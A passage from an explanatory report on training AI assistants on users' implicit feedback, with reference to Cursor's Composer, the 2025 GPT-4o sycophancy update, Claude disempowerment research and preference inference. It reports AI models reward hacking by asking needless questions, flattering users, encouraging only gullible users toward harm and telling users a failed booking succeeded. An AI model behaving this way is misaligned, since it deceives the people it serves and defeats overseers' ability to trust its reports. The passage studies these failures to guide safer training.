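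Tab and Composer could both avoid a penalty by doing less. Tab was meant to do this, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer. But Composer's users had asked for the work, so not doing it was a failure, and the reward didn't penalize it.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish something and are less forgiving, so each hack reveals a problem to fix. Cursor adds that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

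Training on live users' real work leaves a model less room to cheat by exploiting flaws in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano describes models that recognised a simulated environment and tried out tricks there to get a better reward.

The weak point is that the reward must capture what users want. Both hacks arose in training on real users because the reward failed to capture this. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The reward didn't reveal the problem, because the model was avoiding penalties.

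Users also can't object to problems they don't notice. A programmer soon gets annoyed with an agent that keeps asking questions, but she is much less likely to notice a security hole in code she hasn't read. This is the worry with the vibe-coded sessions Baumann and colleagues studied.

### Which reaction to reward

In a chat, the developer has more types of reaction to choose from, and the choice affects what the model learns. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several types, using 3.1 million messages that people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot, an early chatbot built for casual conversation. For each type, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the bot's reply would get the desired reaction. They then had the bot write 20 candidate replies and used the classifier to pick one, without retraining the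 bot.

The table shows each method's win rate against the ordinary bot minus its loss rate, as judged by paid raters. It also shows how many replies a language model classed as controversial or unfriendly.

| Reaction that the classifier predicted | Lead with raters | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary bot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
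| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user replies positively, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply made the bot more provocative but no better. People also reply when they are annoyed. Raters preferred the bot selected for long replies by the largest margin, but it also sent more unfriendly messages than the ordinary bot. A developer who looked only at raters' overall preference would have chosen that signal and missed the increase in unfriendly messages.

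The signals based on positive reactions look safest here, though Pang and colleagues point out that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. The study optimized each signal fairly lightly, because the classifier could only choose among 20 replies that the bot would have written anyway. Meta's later experiment with hearts, which are also positive reactions, shows what can happen when training changes the replies themselves.

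### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. These ratings are explicit feedback, but like most implicit signals they record users' immediate reactions. The update, fully released on 25 April, flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This was sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

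The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it based on the users' reactions.

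The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* investigation, cite three who said that the team responsible for the model's behavior had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If those employees are right, OpenAI had correctly diagnosed the problem but trusted its favourable numbers instead.

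Users complained publicly as soon as the update was out. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that this earlier version, from late March, was also too sycophantic.

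This partly supports Cursor's argument, since real users exposed the problem within a weekend. But they exposed it in public posts, while their ratings and return visits had counted in the model's favour.

It is harder to say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

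Experiments give cleaner evidence that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic model about 9% higher in quality than those of a model that didn't flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than participants who chose another AI to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user felt understood or found the advice useful.

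### Flattering only those who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model that can tell users apart can learn to encourage bad decisions even if most users mark down answers that do so. Without that ability, the low average reward for such answers should discourage the model from giving them.

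One study trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that encouraging a user earns 1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, and that honest advice earns 0 from everybody. The average rewards are then:

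encourage everyone: 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

advise everyone honestly: 0

encourage only gameable users: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

The last policy earns the most reward, however small the gameable group is. It also causes few complaints. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

In another setting, closer to professional work, users asked an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. This can fool anyone who can't see what the tool did, including experts, not just a gullible minority. Similarly, customers in Kongsilp's simulation thanked an agent for failures.

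Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful examples before training helped more. It stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip.

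All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The models were also small by today's standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers made the gameable users easy to spot by describing them to the model as gullible or dependent on it, but the result held without these descriptions.

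### Ratings before and after people act

People who reward answers that harm them might change their view of those answers once they have seen the results. A study of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, gives some evidence of this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for potentially disempowering exchanges. These were exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that someone is under surveillance, or write a break-up message for them to send. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

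The researchers took the ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each group with the average for the whole sample.

| What the exchange could distort | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that the harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
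| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People who had sent a message that Claude wrote sometimes said later that it had ruined a relationship or hadn't sounded like them. Those who had adopted a false belief and acted on it mostly still believed it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation lower. A delayed rating may therefore correct for regret, but not for mistakes the user never discovers.

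The comparison is indirect, because nobody rated the same conversation twice. The ratings in the last column come from different conversations, in which the user had mentioned what happened next. The researchers also looked for expressions of regret when selecting these conversations, which partly explains the low ratings in those groups. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

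Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass on this preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. The rate of disempowering answers among those chosen didn't change much when there were more to choose from. This reward model therefore didn't favor such answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

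These findings provide little evidence about professional work. The study filtered out purely technical conversations. Among the rest, the risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%, and below 1% in software development. Anthropic's summary of the study gives about 3% for law and government and between 5% and 6% for health, but many of those users were presumably clients and patients, not lawyers and doctors.

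### Does expertise protect users?

Experts might be harder to please with a wrong answer. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that they recognise sycophancy and use the assistant's willingness to change its answer to get a better one, while novices push the answer further into error. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure it. The best support comes from the earlier study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, in which experts noticed invented information more often than novices did and ignored it.

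In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), language models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. So these models, at least, are about as likely to agree with a mistaken expert as with a mistaken beginner.

Whether she notices probably depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the tax lawyer tells an assistant that the ruling covers her client's sale. If she knows that a later decision narrowed the ruling and she just misspoke, an answer that agrees with her will look wrong. If she doesn't know about the decision, the same answer will please her, and she may mark down a better one that contradicts her. Her training may make her more confident in the mistake, though none of these studies tested that. They also didn't have verified experts rate flattering and accurate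 answers in their own field, which would be the most direct test.

Experts' reactions can be poor rewards even without flattery, as when experts wrongly dismissed the kidney warnings. Even if expertise protects experts from flattery, the model may still learn to flatter, because novices far outnumber experts, who often fix mistakes without complaining.

The targeting that Williams and colleagues found suggests that a model might also learn to be accurate with users who sound like experts, because they object to flattery, and to flatter everyone else. Nobody has yet demonstrated this with real professionals. A lawyer who tried out such an assistant before recommending it to her clients would see only its accurate answers.

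## Can a need be worked out from behavior that misrepresents it?

A developer who knew exactly how users' behavior departs from their needs could correct for the difference. Search engineers correct for an item's position on the page by dividing its clicks by the chance that someone saw it. Economists and AI researchers have tried more broadly to infer what a person values from all of their choices, including their mistakes.

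### The noisy-choice model

Most of this work assumes that people choose better options more often, though not every time. If V(a) is the value of option a to the person, the probability of choosing it is:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × V) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably choice follows value. A person with β = 0 picks at random, and a person with a very large β almost always picks the best option. Researchers call this noisy rationality. For two options, A and B, the formula reduces to:

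P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))

Suppose a lawyer chooses short answers over long ones 73% of the time. Then β × (V(short) − V(long)) is about 1. Her choices determine only this product, so short answers could be worth one unit more to her than long ones, with β at 1, or two units more, with β at 0.5.

Assuming the wrong β often doesn't matter. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a system using the best-fitting values will act the same way whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β multiplies all the values by the same factor. But β probably changes over a working day. Suppose the lawyer's β was 1 when she chose between short and long answers. Later, when she is in a hurry, it falls to 0.2, and she picks answers with sources over answers without them only 60% of the time. Sources are then worth about two units to her, twice as much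 as brevity, although her choices make brevity look more important.

Many developers rely on this model. Perera and colleagues, for example, trained their reward function for sepsis treatment with the two-option formula, fixing β at 1. For UPSHIFT, Wang and colleagues explicitly make the related but weaker assumption that users' feedback is, on average, an attempt to get a response they will like better.

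The noisy-choice model also treats mistakes as random. Under that assumption, prescribers' habit of dismissing kidney warnings would be evidence that dismissing them was usually the better option.

### Many explanations for the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behavior can separate a person's values from the person's mistakes. They split a person into a set of values and a "planner", which turns values into actions and contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the actions. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, at least three explanations would fit perfectly:

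- She values exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- She values the opposite and gets every decision wrong.
- She values nothing and acts from fixed habit.

Any values can fit a person's behavior if the planner, meaning the assumed way the person turns values into actions, is chosen to match. Economists have a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an observer can always set the value of each action to the logarithm of its probability. These values predict the behavior perfectly but contain no information beyond it.

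Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program that reproduces the person's behavior, each absurd explanation needs only a few more lines. Reversing both the person's true values and her planner would also produce the same behavior, from a program of almost the same length, so simplicity can't even distinguish her goals from their opposites.

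The realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer but don't prove it, and their results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

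People judge each other's mistakes every day, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. Such assumptions make it possible to infer what someone needs from their behavior, but the assumptions can't be learned from that behavior.

The difficulty in practice is choosing between believable explanations, since no developer will consider an absurd one, such as that a programmer hates working code. Take a programmer who approves 97% of an AI agent's actions, about the rate Anthropic observed. She may check every action and find 97% of them acceptable. Or she may check a random 10%, find 70% of those acceptable and approve the rest without reading them, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. This table uses illustrative numbers for 1,000 actions and assumes she never misjudges an action she checks.

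| Share she checks | Share acceptable | Unacceptable actions | Refused | Approved unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 30% | 90% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 10% | 70% | 300 | 30 | 270 |

The record of approvals looks the same in every row, and collecting more approvals would not change that. A developer who rewards approved actions would reward only good work in the first row, but more than a quarter of the rewarded actions in the last row would be unacceptable.

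*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two situations produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

### Two selves and one session length

Some researchers have tried to describe the gap between behavior and benefit explicitly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model someone scrolling through a feed as two selves, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, an item draws the impulsive self straight on to the next one, even if the reflective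 self has had enough. On average:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The developer can observe how many items the user views but not the benefit. Here are some invented values, with W set to 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
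| Stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Same total value, spread over more items | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Each change doubles the session's length, but only one helps the user. If the developer keeps making the original content harder to stop, the user views six items when p reaches 0.8 and gets no net benefit. If p rises any further, she quits, so the developer would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly fall to zero.

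The last row applies best to work tools. An assistant that takes four exchanges to do what it could have done in two will look more engaging. Kleinberg and colleagues give the similar example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The impulsive self matters less here, since few lawyers ask another question about a ruling out of compulsion. The closest equivalent at work is probably approving or dismissing something by reflex, without reading it.

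Two other assumptions in the model don't carry over to expert users. In the model, users leave when they stop benefiting, which limits the harm, but an employee may have to keep using a tool her firm has chosen even if it wastes her time. The model's users also judge correctly what the content is worth when they reflect. A lawyer who doesn't know that a later decision narrowed a ruling will misjudge a summary of it, however carefully she reflects.

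The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is a normative judgment. It is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less obviously right for experts. *The Inversion Problem* (2023), by the same three researchers and Jens Ludwig, notes that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had long practice in a predictable setting. A radiologist's first impression may sometimes deserve more trust than the conclusion she reaches after deliberating.

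### How much a wrong model of the user matters

Any model of how people make mistakes will contain errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much these errors affect the inferred values. They give a worst-case example in which a tiny error in the model makes the inferred values badly wrong. But the example is contrived, because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

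Under a further condition, they prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average difference between real and assumed behavior

The difference here is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The number c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on values. The condition is roughly that behavior responds to values in a consistent direction. For example, if making chocolate more appealing turns someone away from vanilla, making chocolate even more appealing can't bring them back to vanilla. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found simple problems in which this condition fails, even though it sounds natural.

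The researchers also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. When the researchers replaced the system's model of a near-perfect pilot with one that flew more like the players, the estimates of the pad's position improved.

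This supports building better models of users, with two reservations. The researchers assumed that the data would single out one set of values, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The guarantee also weakens as c shrinks, which happens when a user's actions hardly depend on the quality of what she is shown. The model of the user therefore needs to be more accurate when the user pays less attention. If a developer believes that the programmer who approves 97% of actions checks 10% of them when she really checks 5%, the developer will estimate that 30% of the actions are unacceptable when the true share is 60%. If the developer believes she checks all of them when she really checks 95%, the estimate will be 3% when the true share is about 3.2%.

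The kind of mistake matters too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that a system inferred their preferences far worse when it assumed noisy rationality than when it knew their biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more. It would make the same mistake about a lawyer who stops at the first usable summary and never sees the later decision.

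### Assuming more about users

One way to rule out rival explanations is to assume some shared structure, such as people having the same biases in similar tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data. Learning them could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need to combine learning with what is already known about human biases.

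Fatigue is a distortion that developers could plausibly correct for. *The Inversion Problem* cites evidence that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. If similar cases arrive throughout the day, a difference between early and late readings must come from the radiologists, not the patients. A developer who knew how long each radiologist had been working could then estimate what a rested radiologist would have said. As far as the researchers know, developers of medical algorithms typically don't collect this information.

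The method finds only errors that vary with something in the record. If a radiologist misreads a certain shadow at every hour of the day, the misreading will look like her expert opinion. The assumption about similar cases may also be wrong, for instance if emergencies tend to arrive late in the shift.

Developers could make weaker assumptions, but they would learn less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that a person is learning and that her average loss from poor choices approaches zero over time. In general, an observer can then work out which action she prefers in each situation, but not how much worse she considers the others. Assuming noisy rationality allows stronger conclusions, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't capture people's limited abilities, because a perfectly noisy-rational person would have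 to know the exact value of every action.

### Changing what users see

A developer can also run experiments, and *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why watching users may not be enough. Suppose a user tries several tools and keeps choosing the ones that seem to work. She recognises every success but mistakes a quarter of failures for successes. A tool that works 60% of the time will seem to her to work 70% of the time, because 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. If she misjudges all the tools this way, her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an accurate user whose tools really work as often as hers seem to. In simulations of such users, programs given up to 800 choices identified the biased users no better than chance.

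Biechy and colleagues then considered confirmation bias, in which a user discounts failures more heavily the more she trusts a tool. The system can help expose this bias by making the trusted tool fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps using it after an accurate user would give it up. In simulations, it took 16 rounds to separate the two groups reliably when users had to stay with the tool, and 27 when they could choose freely. The same experiment can reveal nothing about a user whose misperceptions don't depend on her beliefs.

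Companies could not use this method on their customers. Biechy and colleagues, who tested no human users, say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

Milder experiments can still be useful. Suppose our programmer agreed to a test with planted dangerous commands, like the one Anthropic gave its paid testers, and caught 10% of them. We could then estimate from her 3% refusal rate that about 30% of the agent's ordinary actions were unacceptable. This assumes that planted problems are as easy to notice as real ones and that she is no more careful during a test. Experiments always need some such assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even when the observer has seen the person in every setting.

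### Outcomes, second opinions and questions

Outcomes provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the user noticed. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who could see whether each choice had really succeeded learned which users were biased. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which data on real decisions can reveal systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers, and gives a statistical test for such mistakes.

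This also requires assumptions. As Rambachan explains in an earlier draft, researchers know neither the decision makers' preferences nor what information they had. Suppose a doctor sends a patient home without a test, and the patient then has a heart attack. The doctor may have underestimated the risk, or judged it correctly but thought the test too dangerous for him. Outcomes can also take months to appear, and some never do. A hospital seldom finds out what a test would have shown in an untested patient.

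A considered judgement is quicker to get. The radiologist could reread a sample of her own cases when rested, or a colleague could review them. That would catch slips and reflexes, but take expert time. It wouldn't catch a mistake that both of them make. The chart reviews of doctors' overrides also showed how much reviewers' standards can differ.

The developer could also ask programmers, "Did you read this before approving it?" Honest answers would distinguish a careful programmer from a careless one. *The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook's feed, which ranked posts by what users were likely to engage with. The feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower than posts from friends of the same race, although users said when asked that they valued both about equally. The researchers attribute the difference to quick, automatic behavior, which a question gives people a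 chance to correct.

Asking users works best for things they are in a position to know. The programmers in METR's study could say how long a task had taken them but wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### When the expert may be right

All these methods let a developer conclude that an expert's choice was a mistake. But the expert may have known something the developer didn't.

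Milli and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated robot that receives orders from a person and can either obey them or act on what it infers the person wants. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of her is right, inference works better than obedience. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot can do worse than if it had obeyed. If the model instead includes things she doesn't care about, the robot still does better than an obedient one in the long run. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards obedience while models of people remain poor.

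A reviewer who sees only a patient's chart is in the same position as a robot with an incomplete model. Suppose a doctor overrides a kidney warning because her patient is dying and has told her that he cares most about pain relief. If her reason isn't in the chart, the reviewer will call the override inappropriate, and a system trained on that label will learn to warn doctors against sound decisions like hers.

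Inferring needs also raises a moral objection, paternalism. Need, as defined here, depends on a person's considered goals, and a developer who claims to know those goals better than the person does can use the word to justify overruling that person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people in the same culture and even within one person over time. A developer may mistake a user's different trade-off for an error. For example, the programmers in METR's trial may have preferred easier work to faster work.

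Deferring to experts on everything can also do harm. Even if reviewers were wrong about some of the kidney overrides, many patients were probably at risk from choices their doctors would not have defended.

It helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about goals. If lawyers keep copying from an outdated summary, the developer could show half of them a note that a later decision has narrowed the ruling. If those lawyers stop using the summary, they were using it because they didn't know about the later decision. If they read the note and carry on, they may have a good reason, and the developer should ask what it is. The test is easy to run and lets the developer leave decisions about what to want to the lawyers, but it works only for facts that somebody has already found.

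## How should usage data from professionals be used in training?

A developer who trains on professionals' behavior needs some evidence besides users' reactions to tell whether the model is improving. The eight steps below are one way to collect and use that evidence. Researchers and companies have tried many of the steps separately, but none of the studies described so far tried all eight together, and some steps are supported only by reasoning.

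### 1. State the need and the outcome

The developer should first write down what users need and what would show that they got it. For the tax lawyer's assistant, the need might be advice that applies current law to the client's facts, and the sign of success might be that a second lawyer who reviews the work before filing finds no serious error. Without such a statement, whatever is easiest to log tends to become the goal. The developer should also list what must not get worse, such as the time lawyers spend checking answers.

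To define success, a developer has to decide whose need counts. A lawyer may want to finish by noon, while her client wants advice that will survive an examination by the tax authority. Some needs, such as understanding a new area of law, have no clear outcome, so a developer who defines success only by what they can measure will neglect them.

This step is advice based on reasoning, though OpenAI's experience supports it. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but the company had no test for it when deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI later said it was adding one.

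### 2. Record what users saw and passed over

If a log records only acceptances, a model that had 500 of 600 suggestions accepted looks the same as one that had 500 of 5,000 accepted. The developer should record everything on the screen and its order, the version of the model that produced it, and whether a person or an automatic setting approved each accepted suggestion. If what appeared was chosen partly at random, the log should also include the probabilities, because later corrections need them.

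The log should also include failed and missing cases. When Cursor discarded invalid tool calls, Composer learned to make invalid calls on hard tasks. If an editor crashes before the programmer can react, the log should record the crash so that nobody mistakes her silence for satisfaction.

GitHub says it may use data from its Copilot assistant for training, including suggestions that users accepted or modified, file names, and how people move around a project. Its list doesn't explicitly include rejected suggestions, though the broader entry for interactions with Copilot's features may cover them.

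Research on clicks supports this step well, since the most reliable rules for interpreting a click depended on knowing which results the user had skipped. But fuller logs contain more of other people's private information.

### 3. Choose signals by their delay and their cost to the user

| Signal | Delay | Cost to the user | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or copying | Seconds | None | Finding output that nobody wants |
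| Edits and follow-up messages | Minutes to hours | None beyond the work itself | Locating the fault |
| A short question, such as "Did you check this?" | Seconds | An interruption | Telling a decision from a habit |
| Another expert's review | Days | None, but the developer pays for it | Finding errors the user missed |
| The result of the work | Weeks or months | Little | Checking all the other signals |

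It makes sense to combine fast signals, which are plentiful, with slow ones, which better reflect what users need. The developer could have experts judge a sample of answers, train a small model to predict those judgments from the faster signals, and use its predictions to label the rest of the log. If experts approve of 90% of the answers that users copied and kept for a week, but only 60% of those that users copied and soon deleted, the two groups should get different labels.

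Combining usage signals doesn't help if they all go wrong for the same reason. A lawyer who doesn't know that a later decision changed the law may copy the outdated answer, leave it unedited and write "thanks". All three signals reflect the same gap in her knowledge, so together they are hardly better evidence than one.

The developer also has to separate general faults from personal preferences. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has stated a preference, and the original recipe may have been fine. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a language model judged that only 47.9% of complaints and corrections should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer thought 86.1% of a sample of the model's judgments were correct. This review tested only the sorting, and training on predicted expert judgments remains a proposal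 in this report.

### 4. Randomise a small part of what users see

Random variation is the best tested of the eight steps. Search engines use it to separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality. PubMed used it to compare two rankings, and METR assigned tasks at random and found that programmers had misjudged how AI affected their speed.

The developer of a professional tool could, in perhaps 2% of searches, swap two results that the system rates about equally. They could also occasionally show a suggestion that a filter would have hidden because it predicted the user would reject it. Otherwise, the developer never gets evidence that the filter was wrong.

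At that rate, a legal database with 5,000 searches a week would produce only 100 swaps, spread over many subjects, so it might need months to learn anything about one of them. Some professionals will also get a slightly worse page. That may be acceptable when swapping two similar search results, but a hospital shouldn't randomly hide warnings about kidney damage without the ethical review it would require for a clinical trial.

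### 5. Estimate expertise for each task, and test the signals at each level

A job title isn't enough to judge a user's expertise at a particular task. Anthropic gives the example of a senior engineer who is a beginner when asking a first question about the programming language Rust. Its classifier therefore rates expertise from the session itself.

Once the developer has such ratings, they can test whether a signal means the same thing at each level of expertise. Reviewers might judge 200 answers that experts accepted and 200 that novices accepted, matched by type of task, and find that 90% of the experts' answers were good, compared with 70% of the novices'. An expert's acceptance would then deserve more weight. If the two figures were about equal, separating the groups would only leave less data in each.

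If a developer used Anthropic's rating to test whether experts correct the model more often, the result would be partly circular, because the rating itself depends partly on who corrects whom. It would be safer to ask a sample of users about their training and experience and compare their answers with the ratings. The ratings are also hard to check, since Anthropic says that its sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard. There are good reasons for this step, but it has had little direct testing.

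### 6. Have independent experts judge a random sample

The reviewers should be specialists who didn't take part in the original work, and they shouldn't know which model produced an answer or how the user reacted. The sample should come from everything the system showed, including answers that users rejected and answers from sessions they left without giving feedback. Reviewing only complaints would miss mistakes that users overlooked or fixed without reporting.

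Asking professionals narrow questions is probably best. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked people to compare two revised answers, the task proved too difficult because the answers were long and covered many subjects. It is easier for a tax specialist to say whether an answer states current law, and whether it omits anything that would change the advice, than to say which of two long answers is better overall.

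In medicine, chart reviews of overridden warnings showed that doctors were often right to override some kinds of warnings and usually wrong to override others. Override counts alone could not show this difference.

### 7. Limit how far training pushes one signal

Developers can give users' reactions a small weight, keep separate rewards for accuracy and safety, and stop training before the gains level off. Meta's experiment with hearts supports using a small weight, because the version with the larger weight lost much more of its helpfulness score. But limiting the influence of reactions also gives up some real improvements, and even the smaller weight had side effects.

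The developer also needs to monitor what the reward leaves out, such as the length of answers, how often the model declines to act, and how much checking users have to do. Jackson and colleagues mention a model that learns to split code into needlessly small functions because this improves its score on a complexity measure. Someone reading the code would notice the problem, but a developer looking only at the score would see an improvement.

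Someone must be able to stop a release. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, including concerns that testers can't quantify, even when live comparisons look good. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's commitment to them doesn't show that they work.

### 8. Follow outcomes for weeks

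According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents work for hours at a time, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Even then, a programmer who has just read an invoice function won't know that a customer will later find a total off by a cent.

Fast training makes it hard to follow outcomes long enough to catch such errors. With a new version every five hours, about 200 versions could appear in six weeks, and the one responsible for an outcome would be replaced long before the outcome was known. The developer could keep a small random group of willing users on a fixed version and compare their results with everyone else's, though those users would miss some improvements. The developer can also use outcomes to check which of the faster signals predicted them, and then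 adjust the weights from step 3.

Often the developer can't see the outcome, as with the code from Anthropic's sessions. Customers would have to report it, and those with good results might be more willing to do so. Studies of code survival show that outcomes can be tracked over long periods, but they don't show that training on those outcomes produces a better model.

### An audit with invented numbers

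Suppose a company gives two versions of the tax assistant, A and B, to randomly chosen lawyers. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Lawyers accept 80% of A's answers and 88% of B's. Independent experts judge 85% of A's accepted answers and 40% of its rejected ones good. For B, the figures are 75% and 30%. The overall share of good answers is:

A: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76

B: 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.696, or about 70%

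| Out of 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good and accepted | 680 | 660 |
| Bad and accepted | 120 | 220 |
| Good and rejected | 80 | 36 |
| Bad and rejected | 120 | 84 |
| *All good answers* | *760* | *696* |

Acceptance rose by eight percentage points and quality fell by about six. The number of bad answers that lawyers used in their work almost doubled.

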